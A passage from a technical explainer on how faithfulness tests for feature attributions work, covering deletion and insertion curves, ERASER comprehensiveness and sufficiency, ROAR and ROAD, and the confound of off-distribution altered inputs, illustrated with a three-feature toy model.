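Every order ends with the same drop of 5, so the scores differ only in how quickly the output falls. The order 2, 3, 1 scores worst because its second deletion changes nothing, since the product z₂·z₃ is already zero. The bad attribution (0,0,5) ranks feature 3 first and ties features 1 and 2, so it scores 3 or 2.25 depending on how the evaluator breaks the tie. Both scores are worse than that of the order 1, 2, 3.

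The evaluator can also delete the least relevant features first. As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, a good ranking should then produce a plateau followed by a sharp drop, so a smaller area is better. For the ranking 1, 2, 3, the reversed deletions lower the score by 0, 2, 2 and 5. The area is 2.25, the smallest of any order.

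Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of heatmap on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. They replaced patches of 9 × 9 pixels with random values and stopped after 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image, so the ranking of the remaining 84% had no effect on the result. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network while preserving its total, had the largest area on all three datasets. Heatmaps based on the size of the gradient did worse than a random order on one dataset. Samek and colleagues suggest this happened because the classifier had been trained on a different collection of photographs.

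### Insertion and deletion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion metrics, the most familiar names for these tests, along with an attribution method also called RISE. The deletion metric is the area under the curve of the class probability as the most important pixels are removed, and lower is better. The insertion metric starts from an empty or blurred canvas and measures the area under the class probability curve as pixels are added, most important first, and higher is better.

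If the deletion and insertion tests both cover all the features and fill the gaps in the same way, they repeat the two deletion orders above. The deletion test measures the area under the curve, and AOPC measures the area over it. Inserting the top k features produces the same input as deleting all the others, so the insertion curve is the least-relevant-first curve read backwards. For the ranking 1, 2, 3, the scores during deletion are 5, 2, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1.75, which is 5 − 3.25. The scores during insertion are 0, 3, 3 and 5, with a mean of 2.75, which is 5 − 2.25.

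Petsiuk and colleagues replace missing pixels differently in the two tests. For insertion they use a blurred version of the image, because adding pixels to a plain canvas can create false evidence. For example, an oval patch on a grey background may look like a balloon to the classifier. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. Both choices are sensible, but a method's insertion and deletion scores therefore differ in how missing pixels are replaced, as well as in whether pixels are added or removed.

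The choice of replacement image can determine which method scores better. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) compared a RISE heatmap with one from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, by deleting the most relevant pixels first. For a picture of a flamingo, changing only the replacement image reversed which heatmap scored better.

Insertion and deletion also favour heatmaps of different shapes. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that insertion starts far from the original image, where a spread-out heatmap helps by adding secondary evidence early, while deletion starts at the original and favours sharp heatmaps. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the paper's own attribution method got better deletion scores with a finer grid and better insertion scores with a coarser one. A developer can therefore improve either score while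 worsening the other by changing the grid resolution. The paper prefers deletion because it tests the model on inputs closer to the original image.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and prediction gaps

A curve requires many runs of the model. For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed two simpler measures in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. If S is the set of words that the explanation selects, then

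comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x_∖S),
sufficiency = s(x) − s(x_S).

Comprehensiveness is how much the probability falls when the selected words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words are kept, so lower is better, despite the name. When an attribution scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues can select the top-scoring words, taking as many as human annotators marked on average. To avoid relying on one cut-off, they also average each metric over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, as in AOPC.

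These are the averaged results for film reviews and for e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. "Attention" ranks words by the weights the model uses to combine them.

| Ranking | Reviews: comprehensiveness ↑ | Reviews: sufficiency ↓ | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness ↑ | e-SNLI: sufficiency ↓ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
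| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME was best on both measures here and on six of the seven datasets. The two measures rank the other methods differently. On film reviews, the gradient scores better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. On e-SNLI, attention scores better than a random ranking on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency, even though both measures use the same ranking of the words.

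For tabular data, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) offer a similar pair of measures in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark with seven real-world datasets from areas such as lending and health care. These measures perturb features at random instead of deleting them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average of |s(x) − s(x′)| when x′ perturbs only the top k features. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same average when x′ perturbs only the others. A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU.

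Taking the absolute value of the score change matters when a feature counts against the prediction, as Shanklin and colleagues note in their comparison of these criteria. Take s(z) = 2·z₁ − 3·z₂ at (1,1), with an explanation that may select one feature. Deleting feature 1 lowers the score by 2, and deleting feature 2 raises it by 3. Feature 1 therefore scores higher on comprehensiveness (2 against −3), but feature 2 scores higher on the absolute gap (3 against 2). DeYoung and colleagues treat negative comprehensiveness as a sign that something is wrong with the explanation. In their survey, Subhash and colleagues write DeYoung and colleagues' formula with absolute value bars, which would turn the same result into a good score.

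PGI also depends on the size of the perturbation. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) illustrates this with a classifier that outputs 1 if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and ignores x₂. An explanation that ranks x₁ first is better than one that ranks x₂ first. Perturbing x₂ always gives a gap of zero, but so does perturbing x₁ by too little to cross the threshold. At x₁ = 2, for instance, no change smaller than 2 can distinguish the two explanations. The paper objects that choosing a suitable perturbation width requires knowing in advance which explanation to expect, and it found PGI unstable even at large widths.

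### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a feature that the explanation ranks highly although the model does not rely on it. A false negative is a feature that the model relies on although the explanation ranks it low. Subhash and colleagues classify comprehensiveness as a test for false positives and sufficiency as a test for false negatives. The same reasoning extends to the other tests:

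| Error sought | Tests | Sign of the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positives | Most relevant first, deletion, comprehensiveness, PGI | Altering the top features changes little |
| False negatives | Least relevant first, insertion, sufficiency, PGU | Altering the other features changes a lot |

DeYoung and colleagues describe comprehensiveness differently, as a measure of whether the explanation selected all the features needed for the prediction, which sounds like a test for false negatives.

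Both descriptions need qualification. An explanation that selects every feature gets the best possible comprehensiveness, no matter how many of those features are irrelevant. False positives lower the score only when the number of selected features is fixed, because each irrelevant feature then takes the place of a relevant one and so also creates a false negative.

If the features do not interact, the two kinds of test even become interchangeable. Let Δ(S) be the drop from deleting the set S, as before, and let Sᶜ be all the other features. Comprehensiveness is Δ(S), and sufficiency is Δ(Sᶜ), because keeping only S means deleting the rest. Without interactions, the drops add up:

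Δ(S) + Δ(Sᶜ) = s(x) − s(x′).

The right-hand side does not depend on the explanation, so a change in the explanation that raises comprehensiveness lowers sufficiency by the same amount. The two measures must therefore rank explanations the same way. Any difference in ranking, such as the one on e-SNLI, must come from interactions or from differences in how the tests alter the input.

### Features that need each other and features that replace each other

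Two kinds of interaction have opposite effects on the tests. In an AND, the model needs both features, just as a reader needs both words in "not good" to recognise a negative opinion. In an OR, either feature is enough, as when a review contains both "terrible" and "awful". The table below compares features 1 and 2 in two variants of the three-feature model, with either an AND or an OR between features 2 and 3. Both variants score 5 at (1,1,1).

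| Model | Lost by deleting only feature 1 | Lost by deleting only feature 2 | Score with only feature 1 | Score with only feature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND: 2·z₁ + 3·z₂·z₃ | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| OR: 2·z₁ + 3·max(z₂, z₃) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose an explanation may name only one of these two features. With the AND, feature 2 scores better on a deletion test, because deleting it removes the pair's whole contribution of 3 points. Feature 1 scores better on a retention test, because feature 2 contributes nothing on its own. With the OR, both results are reversed, because deleting feature 2 loses no points while feature 3 remains, and keeping only feature 2 preserves 3 of the 5 points.

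In the OR model, feature 2 counts as a false positive under the deletion test, although it is half of the model's strongest evidence. The score is low because the explanation omits feature 3, a false negative, so the description by DeYoung and colleagues fits better here. An explanation that selects both features 2 and 3 passes both tests in both models, because deleting the pair removes 3 points and keeping it preserves 3.

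Deletion tests show whether the model still works without the selected features, and retention tests show whether it works with those features alone. Deletion tests are more useful for removing a bias from a model, because a redundant feature could preserve the bias, while retention tests are more useful for finding a short justification of a decision.

### What a ranking leaves out

The attributions (3,2,2), (4,1,1) and (3,1,1) all rank feature 1 first and features 2 and 3 equal. A ranking test uses the attribution only to decide which features to alter at each step. With the same rule for ties, the three attributions therefore produce the same altered inputs and the same test result, for any model and any test in this section so far. Infidelity, by contrast, distinguishes them.

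The argument also applies to the vectors (1000, 1, 1) and (3.02, 3.01, 3.01), which have the same ranking, although the second suggests that the three features are almost equally important. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, use the same reasoning to prove that insertion, deletion and two related image tests ignore a constant added to every attribution value. They are particularly concerned about noise, because a heatmap with a faint haze over the whole background can score as well as a clean one if the haze stays below the values of the important pixels.

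Some uses need only the ranking. A lender who must name the principal reasons for refusing a loan needs the right features at the top of the list, not their exact values. But if the lender also reports that debt mattered twice as much as income, a ranking test provides no evidence for that claim.

Li and colleagues say that all existing perturbation tests consider only the ranking of features. This is an overstatement, because they count Ancona and colleagues' work among these tests, and its sensitivity-n metric uses the sums of the attribution values.

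### Taking magnitude into account

Walker and colleagues keep the insertion and deletion curves but add a penalty for attribution values that do not match them. Let M_k be the model's output after k steps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 without reversing direction. Let D_k be the share of the total attribution that belongs to the top k features, using absolute values:

D_k = ∑_{i≤k} |φᵢ| / ∑_{i≤d} |φᵢ|,

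with the features numbered in ranked order. The magnitude aligned score for insertion is the area under M_k − |M_k − D_k|. For deletion, 1 − D_k takes the place of D_k, and the penalty is added instead of subtracted because lower scores are better. There is no penalty if each feature's share of the attribution equals its share of the change in the output.

In one example, an image of a warplane, one heatmap had a slightly higher insertion score than another (0.992 against 0.975) but was much noisier. Subtracting penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 reversed their order, giving scores of 0.809 and 0.908.

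The three-feature model shows more exactly what the penalty rewards. For the ranking 1, 2, 3, the rescaled output is 0, 0.6, 0.6, 1 during insertion and 1, 0.4, 0, 0 during deletion. Taking the mean over the four points as the area gives the following scores:

| Attribution | Insertion ↑ | Deletion ↓ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3,2,2) | 0.479 | 0.464 |
| (4,1,1) | 0.475 | 0.408 |
| (3,1,1) | 0.500 | 0.400 |
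| (3,2,0) | 0.450 | 0.350 |

The penalty separates the three attributions that share a ranking, and the Shapley values (3,1,1) score best among them in both tests. But the best score in the deletion test goes to (3,2,0), which gives feature 2 two points and feature 3 none, although the two features are interchangeable. This is because deleting feature 3 makes no difference once feature 2 has been deleted. Magnitude alignment compares the attribution with the changes along a single order of deletion, and when features interact, those changes depend on the order. Walker and colleagues recommend also looking at the insertion score minus the deletion score, but this is 0.1 for both (3,1,1) and (3,2,0).

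The scores still don't reflect the attribution's total, because D_k is a proportion, or its signs, because D_k uses absolute values. Walker and colleagues report that, on two image datasets and two networks, their metric was 4 times more sensitive to changes in the attributions than existing ones. They also report that it was 2 times more consistent and 1.6 times less affected by the choice of filling, but these results concern its reliability rather than its validity.

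Li and colleagues use attribution magnitudes to separate false positives from false negatives. Soundness is the degree to which the features that receive attribution are predictive. Completeness, which here does not mean the sum rule, is the degree to which the attribution includes all the predictive features. Suppose the three-feature model had a fourth input that it ignored. The attribution (5,0,0,0) would be sound but incomplete, because it omits features 2 and 3. The attribution (3,1,1,2) would be complete but partly unsound, because it assigns 2 to the unused input. Reporting the two qualities separately avoids a weakness of the ranking tests, in which a false positive and a false negative usually occur together.

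### Can the explanation predict the output?

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) avoid altered inputs altogether in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. They compare real inputs that have an explanation in common. Let ŷ(x) be the predicted class, e(x) the explanation and x′ another input drawn from the data the model will meet in use. Then

consistency(x) = Pr( ŷ(x′) = ŷ(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) ),
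sufficiency(x) = Pr( ŷ(x′) = ŷ(x), given that e(x) also applies to x′ ).

Suppose a model labels a landscape "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency requires the same label for every picture that gets this explanation. Sufficiency requires the same label for every picture that contains a zebra, even if its explanation mentions a baobab tree instead. Consistency averaged over all inputs equals the accuracy of someone who sees only the explanation and guesses each class as often as it occurs with that explanation.

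Because both quantities depend on the data, the same explanations can be more faithful for data from one place than for data from another. Dasgupta and colleagues note that an explanation of an animal recogniser can safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

Their sufficiency is well suited to rules, which specify where they apply. It is difficult to use for attributions, because a vector such as (3,1,1) doesn't specify which other inputs it covers. They therefore study only the consistency of LIME, SHAP and the gradient. They prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Its values sum to the score minus a constant, so two inputs with the same values must have the same score and hence the same class. LIME is not perfectly consistent, and neither is the gradient unless the explanation also includes a constant offset.

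This is a weaker reason to prefer SHAP than it appears, because the proof uses only the sum rule. A method that always assigned the whole score difference to the last feature, as in (0,0,5), would also be perfectly consistent. Consistency measures whether the explanation contains enough information to recover the prediction, whether or not it credits the right features.

Consistency is also hard to measure on data because detailed attributions hardly ever repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that nobody can verify faithfulness from samples unless the explanations compress the inputs, so that many inputs share the same explanation. *DISCRET* (2024), which applies the two measures to models of medical and other treatment effects, estimates consistency by comparing each input with the others that have the same explanation. It calculates the fraction of those that also have the same prediction.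 An input with a unique explanation contributes zero, so a method with a proven consistency of 1 can get an estimate of 0 if no two of its explanations match.

### Controlling how much text remains

Some tests for language models remove words at random, with probabilities that depend on the attribution. This uses the attribution's magnitude but introduces a new bias, which Huang and Chan (2026) examine in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*.

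The tests in question, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, are soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Let aᵢ be the attribution of word i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, the evaluator keeps each word with probability aᵢ and replaces the internal representation of the others with zeros. Let D be the resulting distance between the model's original and new probabilities for the next word, and D₀ the distance when every word is zeroed. Then

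Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀.

Soft-NC removes each word with probability aᵢ and equals D/D₀. Higher is better for both.

Attributions with larger values keep more words, which can bias Soft-NS. If one method gives two words 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.09 and 0.01, the first keeps ten times as many words on average, even though the proportions are the same. On film reviews with the language model Llama, random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132 on Soft-NS, while DeepLIFT, an established gradient-like method, kept 20 and scored 0.087. Random attributions beat every method except Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan propose in the same paper and which kept 62 words. Their evidence for a similar bias in Soft-NC is weaker, since random attributions scored 0.005 and DeepLIFT 0.006.

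Their remedy is to raise all the attribution values to a power α, chosen separately for each attribution so that the average probability equals a target π:

(1/m) · ∑ᵢ aᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of words. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words for Soft-NS and removes the same expected number for Soft-NC. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

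Huang and Chan tested nine attributions, including random ones, on five datasets with Llama (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). For Soft-NS, the correction worked as intended and random attributions fell to last place on average for both models, but no method was clearly best. For Soft-NC, Grad-ELLM had the highest average for both models, but random attributions still beat several established methods. Most methods outperformed random attributions only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the attributions misrank the most important words.

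Grad-ELLM's lead in Soft-NC is also fragile. For one model, its average was 0.520 against 0.517 for DeepLIFT. For the other, the averages were 0.919 and 0.887, but Grad-ELLM would rank fourth without a single dataset of yes/no questions. Soft-NC has no upper limit, and Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 on that dataset, while most scores elsewhere were below 0.8.

Equalising the number of words still leaves the result dependent on how the evaluator scales each method's values to lie between 0 and 1. With π = 0.5, the values (0.9, 0.1) stay as they are, while (0.09, 0.01) becomes roughly (0.61, 0.39). The second attribution now looks much less selective, although it originally differed from the first only by a factor of ten. Tests that delete a fixed number of top-ranked words avoid both problems but ignore magnitude.

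## What happens to these tests when the altered inputs are unlike the training data?

Almost every test described so far runs the model on altered inputs, such as a photograph with grey patches or a review with half its words missing. These inputs are usually off-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. If the model's score falls after a deletion, the deletion may have removed evidence the model relied on, or the model may be reacting to an off-distribution input, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

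*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how much accuracy can fall because altered images are unlike the training data. A ResNet-50 image classifier labelled 76.68% of the ImageNet test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were set to the average colour. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the evidence needed for the task had therefore survived the deletion, so the first network's drop in accuracy is weak evidence of which pixels it had relied on. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also finds that scores in deletion tests fall both because information is lost and because the altered images are unlike the training data.

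### Models that differ only on altered inputs

A variant of the three-feature model makes the problem exact. Suppose features 2 and 3 are copies of each other, so that in real data they are always both 0 or both 1. Let

s(z) = 3·z₁ + 2·z₂·z₃ + c·(z₂ − z₃)².

The last term is zero on every real input, so the value of c doesn't affect the model's accuracy, and the training data provide no information about it. But deleting feature 2 from (1,1,1) gives (1,0,1), an input that never occurs, where the score is 3 + c.

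| c | Drop from deleting feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Features 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −8 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Deleting feature 1, or both copies, produces another real input, so those drops are the same for every c. Deleting only one copy removes no information, because the other copy remains, but the drop can be any number.

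A deletion test can also rank two attributions in opposite orders for models that agree on all real data. When c = 0, deleting the features in the order 1, 2, 3 gives an average drop (AOPC) of 3.25, against 3 for the order 2, 1, 3. When c = −8, the averages are 5.25 and 7, so the second order scores higher.

### Retraining on the altered data

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

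1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of the pixels with the average colour. Do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. For each percentage, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The better the attribution, the more the accuracy should fall.

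They used ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes), and trained five networks for every setting. Their two controls, a random ranking and a filter that highlights edges, did not use the model.

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every percentage. Averaging each of them over 15 noisy copies of the image, a technique called SmoothGrad, did not help. But squaring the 15 values before averaging them, or taking their variance, produced rankings far better than random. Squaring without the noisy copies helped only slightly, and Hooker and colleagues do not explain the rest of the improvement.

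Retraining removes the mismatch between training and test data, but it tests a different network from the one the attribution explains. The new network can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. Suppose a model computes 3·z₁ + 2·z₂ and ignores feature 3, a copy of feature 2. Deleting feature 2 lowers the model's score by 2, which correctly shows that the model relies on it. A model retrained without feature 2 can use feature 3 instead and reproduce every score, so ROAR finds no loss. That is also correct, because feature 3 contains the same information. An auditor who asks whether a lender's model used applicants' postcodes needs the first result, while a lender who wonders whether it could stop collecting postcodes needs the second.

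Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, which is one reason they test several percentages. This does not fully solve the problem, because an accurate attribution for 3·z₁ + 2·z₂ gives feature 3 a zero, the same as any irrelevant feature, so the evaluator may delete it very late. If an attribution wrongly credits both copies, the evaluator deletes them early, and that attribution can earn the better ROAR score.

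Their own demonstration on artificial data has a similar difficulty. Each input has 16 features,

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,

and the class depends on whether z is positive. Only four entries of the vector a are non-zero, so only four features contain information about z. Hooker and colleagues deleted the other twelve first, which they call the worst possible ranking. Accuracy with retraining did not fall until all twelve were gone. Without retraining it fell quickly, and they take this as evidence that the direct test fails. But the noise η is present in all 16 features, and the least-squares model they used will generally give the other twelve non-zero weights in order to subtract it (such features are known as suppressor variables). Deleting them really does damage that model. The ranking is the worst possible for finding information about the class, but not for finding what the model uses.

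In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) left ROAR out of their benchmark because ROAR evaluates attributions of the data, while the methods they compare are meant to describe one particular model. They also point out that a retrained network may learn from the shape of the deleted region.

### When the mask gives away the class

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so the evaluator greys out the object. A retrained network can then predict the class from the position of the grey area. Its accuracy stays high, so the good attribution gets a bad score.

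They analyse the leak with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask (the set of deleted pixels) and x̃ the altered image. Then

I(x̃; C) = I(x̃; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x̃).

The left-hand side limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information the altered image gives about the class when the mask is already known, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information the mask gives by itself. The third is the information the mask would add if the altered image were already known. If the fill is a constant grey, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and the whole second term leaks into the result.

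In the left-or-right example, with both classes equally common and the object fully deleted, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits. The total is 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy. If the fill matched the background so well that nobody could find the deleted area, the third term, which is subtracted, would be 1 bit instead. The total would then be 0, as it should be when all the evidence is gone.

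The leak is large on real data. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Random masks contain no information about the class, so leakage may partly explain why established attributions did worse than a random ranking under ROAR.

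Their remedy, ROAD (short for "remove and debias"), replaces deleted pixels with a fill that is harder to detect, then runs the original network without retraining. Each deleted pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Because some neighbours may also be missing, the method solves a system of linear equations, one for each missing pixel. It then adds a little random noise to hide the exact averages.

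Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 and calculated how well the rankings from different versions of the test agreed:

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Linear fill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
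| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The paper uses the last two rows to argue for skipping the retraining, which reduced the time needed to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. More importantly here, skipping it means the test again measures the network that the attributions describe.

The improvements are in reliability. Two deletion orders can agree and both be wrong, and they can legitimately disagree when features interact. Rong and colleagues themselves doubt that perfect agreement is desirable.

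A neighbour-based fill is also biased, because it can restore scattered pixels almost exactly but not a large deleted area. Deleting pixels according to a coarse heatmap may therefore remove more information than deleting them according to a precise one. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing alone raised a heatmap's ROAR performance to about that of two methods that had been slightly ahead.

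### Separating the deletion order from the way of deleting

A deletion test removes regions in an order set by the attribution, and its occlusion strategy determines how the deleted regions look to the model. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) varied the strategy while keeping the attribution methods the same. They combined five kinds of fill, four region sizes and two differently trained versions of ResNet-50, for a total of 40 strategies. Deleting the most relevant regions first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and deleting the least relevant first produced 23. They point out that someone who wants to promote a method can pick the setup in which it performs best.

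To compare strategies without using any attribution, they delete regions in random order and average the probability of the original class over the deletions. A high average means that the model can still use what remains of the image. The average varied most with the kind of fill, typically by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the regions' shape. Fills painted by a diffusion model, which generates realistic images, had the highest averages. Patches from other photographs look natural but gave low averages, because their content contradicts the rest of the picture. The version of ResNet-50 trained with a more elaborate procedure still gave the original class a high probability on images with plain patches, while the standard version did not. People therefore can't judge by eye whether an altered image is off-distribution for a given model.

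However, a high average does not guarantee a useful test, because a fill that restored the original photograph perfectly would get the highest possible average but leave the test with nothing to measure.

If random deletion gives an average score of r, even a perfect ranking can lower the average of the most-relevant-first curve by at most r and raise that of the least-relevant-first curve by at most 1 − r. A harsh fill brings r close to zero, so the most-relevant-first test can barely separate good methods from bad. Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract the most-relevant-first average from the least-relevant-first average and call the difference the symmetric relevance gain. With this measure, the 40 strategies produced only 7 different rankings of the methods, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

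Subtracting one curve from the other cancels off-distribution effects that are common to both, but not effects that depend on which feature is missing. In the model with the free constant c, the symmetric relevance gain is 1 for the order 1, 2, 3 and 0 for the order 2, 1, 3, whatever the value of c, because c raises or lowers both curves equally. If we replace the last term of the model with c·(1 − z₂)·z₃, which is non-zero only when feature 2 is missing and feature 3 is present, and set c = −8, the two orders score 3 and 4, so the wrong one scores higher again.

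### Training the model to accept deletions

An alternative is to train one model on altered inputs and use it to evaluate every attribution method. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) continue training an existing image classifier with one random patch missing from half of the images. Because the patch is random, the mask contains no information about the class (I(M; C) = 0). To evaluate a method, they delete each of 16 patches in turn and calculate the rank correlation between the patches' total attributions and the resulting drops in the logit.

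After the extra training, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.9% on intact photographs, and from 41.9% to 54.0% when the most damaging patch was missing from each photograph. The model also stayed similar to the original. The probabilities the two assigned to the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and a network of a different design.

The rankings of attribution methods with and without the extra training had a correlation of 0.89. The confound therefore seems modest when only a sixteenth of the image is missing, unlike in Hooker and colleagues' test, which removed 90% of the pixels. Still, the extra training moved a version of integrated gradients into first place, ahead of Grad-CAM and its relatives. Even that version had a correlation of only 0.25 with the measured drops.

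For text, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) add to the training data a copy of each example that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and has the same label. This lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and raised accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points.

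Training on altered texts also changed the faithfulness scores considerably. On SNLI, one of the six datasets, Hase and colleagues searched for the few words that best preserve the model's confidence. The best search gave a sufficiency of −1.65 points for the ordinary model and 14.16 for the model trained on altered texts, where lower is better. The negative score means the ordinary model was more confident with a few words than with the whole text. Hase and colleagues attribute its better scores to its unfamiliarity with such inputs, which makes it easier to find combinations of words that push its confidence to an extreme. They consider it a mistake to prefer ordinary models because those models look easier to explain.

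### Faithfulness as agreement plus validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make training on altered inputs part of the definition of faithfulness. They define an attribution as faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions (such as masking a word) and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the attribution predicts the effect of every intervention in the family to within ξ.
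- Validity: the model's training included the altered states that the interventions create, or explicitly regularised the model for them.

Infidelity and similar metrics test only agreement. In the three-feature example with c = −8, the occlusion attribution (3,10,10) exactly predicts the effect of each single-feature deletion, so it satisfies agreement with ξ = 0. It fails validity because the altered input (1,0,1) is not in the training data.

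Madsen and colleagues used these conditions to design Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Unlike standard next-word training, which does not usually include masking, its training replaces random words with a mask marker and teaches the model to restore them. The marker can therefore stand for an absent word, and a word's attribution is the drop in the output's logit when the marker replaces it. The model also attributes its output to topics and other concepts. It computes each logit as a sum of concept contributions and a remainder, so agreement is exact for those contributions. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

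Under this definition, an evaluator must name the interventions, which published faithfulness scores often leave implicit. The definition guarantees nothing about interventions outside the named family. For example, scores computed by masking one word at a time correctly predict the effect of masking any single word, by construction, but not the effect of masking two words that interact. Most existing models were also not trained on altered inputs, so nearly every deletion test on them fails the validity condition, as would an exactly calculated Shapley value with an arbitrary baseline.

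### Is off-distribution behaviour still the model's behaviour?

One reply is that unfamiliar inputs don't confound these tests. A trained model is a fixed function, and its score on an unusual input is as much a fact about it as its score on a normal one. Hase and colleagues accept this reply. They write that for a single trained model there is "no ambiguity about what causes a drop", because replacing the features changed the prediction. A model that had been trained on inputs like the altered one would be a different model.

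Hase and colleagues object that people misinterpret off-distribution results. They expect readers to take an attribution as a description of what the model learned from data. Suppose a language model learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and an evaluator explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask marker. Every explanation then depends on the model's score for the marker. The marker never occurred in training, so that score depends largely on the random initial weights and the developers' settings. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned".

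The reply does show that deletion tests accurately measure the model's behavior. With c = −8, the score does fall by 10 when feature 2 is removed, which matters to anyone who expects dirty lenses, broken sensors or deliberate tampering. But this drop does not justify the usual conclusion that feature 2 contributed more to the original score than feature 1. An evaluator can check how arbitrary a result is by retraining the model from a different random start. When Hesse and colleagues repeated their extra training with different random seeds, the rankings of attribution methods had correlations of at least 0.996.

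Training on altered inputs can itself change the behaviour under study. Suppose a developer trains the three-feature model on copies of each input with feature 2 or feature 3 deleted, keeping the original score as the target. The target for (1,0,1) is then 5, so c must be 2, and deleting either feature alone has no effect. This is a sensible way to treat missing data, but if the deployed model has c = 0, it behaves differently from the retrained one.

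Realistic fills lead to the same result without any training. Sarpong and Commey distinguish marginal fills, which draw the missing values without regard to the remaining features, from conditional fills, which draw values that are plausible given those features. The two are equivalent only when the features are independent. In the example, a conditional fill sets feature 2 back to 1 because feature 3 is 1, so the score does not change. Deleting either copy also leaves the score unchanged for the model 3·z₁ + 2·z₂, although this model uses feature 2 and ignores feature 3.

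If two features are identical throughout the data, an evaluator can tell from a model's behaviour which one it uses only by running it on inputs where the two differ, and every such input is off-distribution. For example, if a lender's data contain a postcode and an exact duplicate of it under another name, an auditor has to test the model on applications where the two postcodes don't match.

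## What does the sensitivity of an attribution measure?

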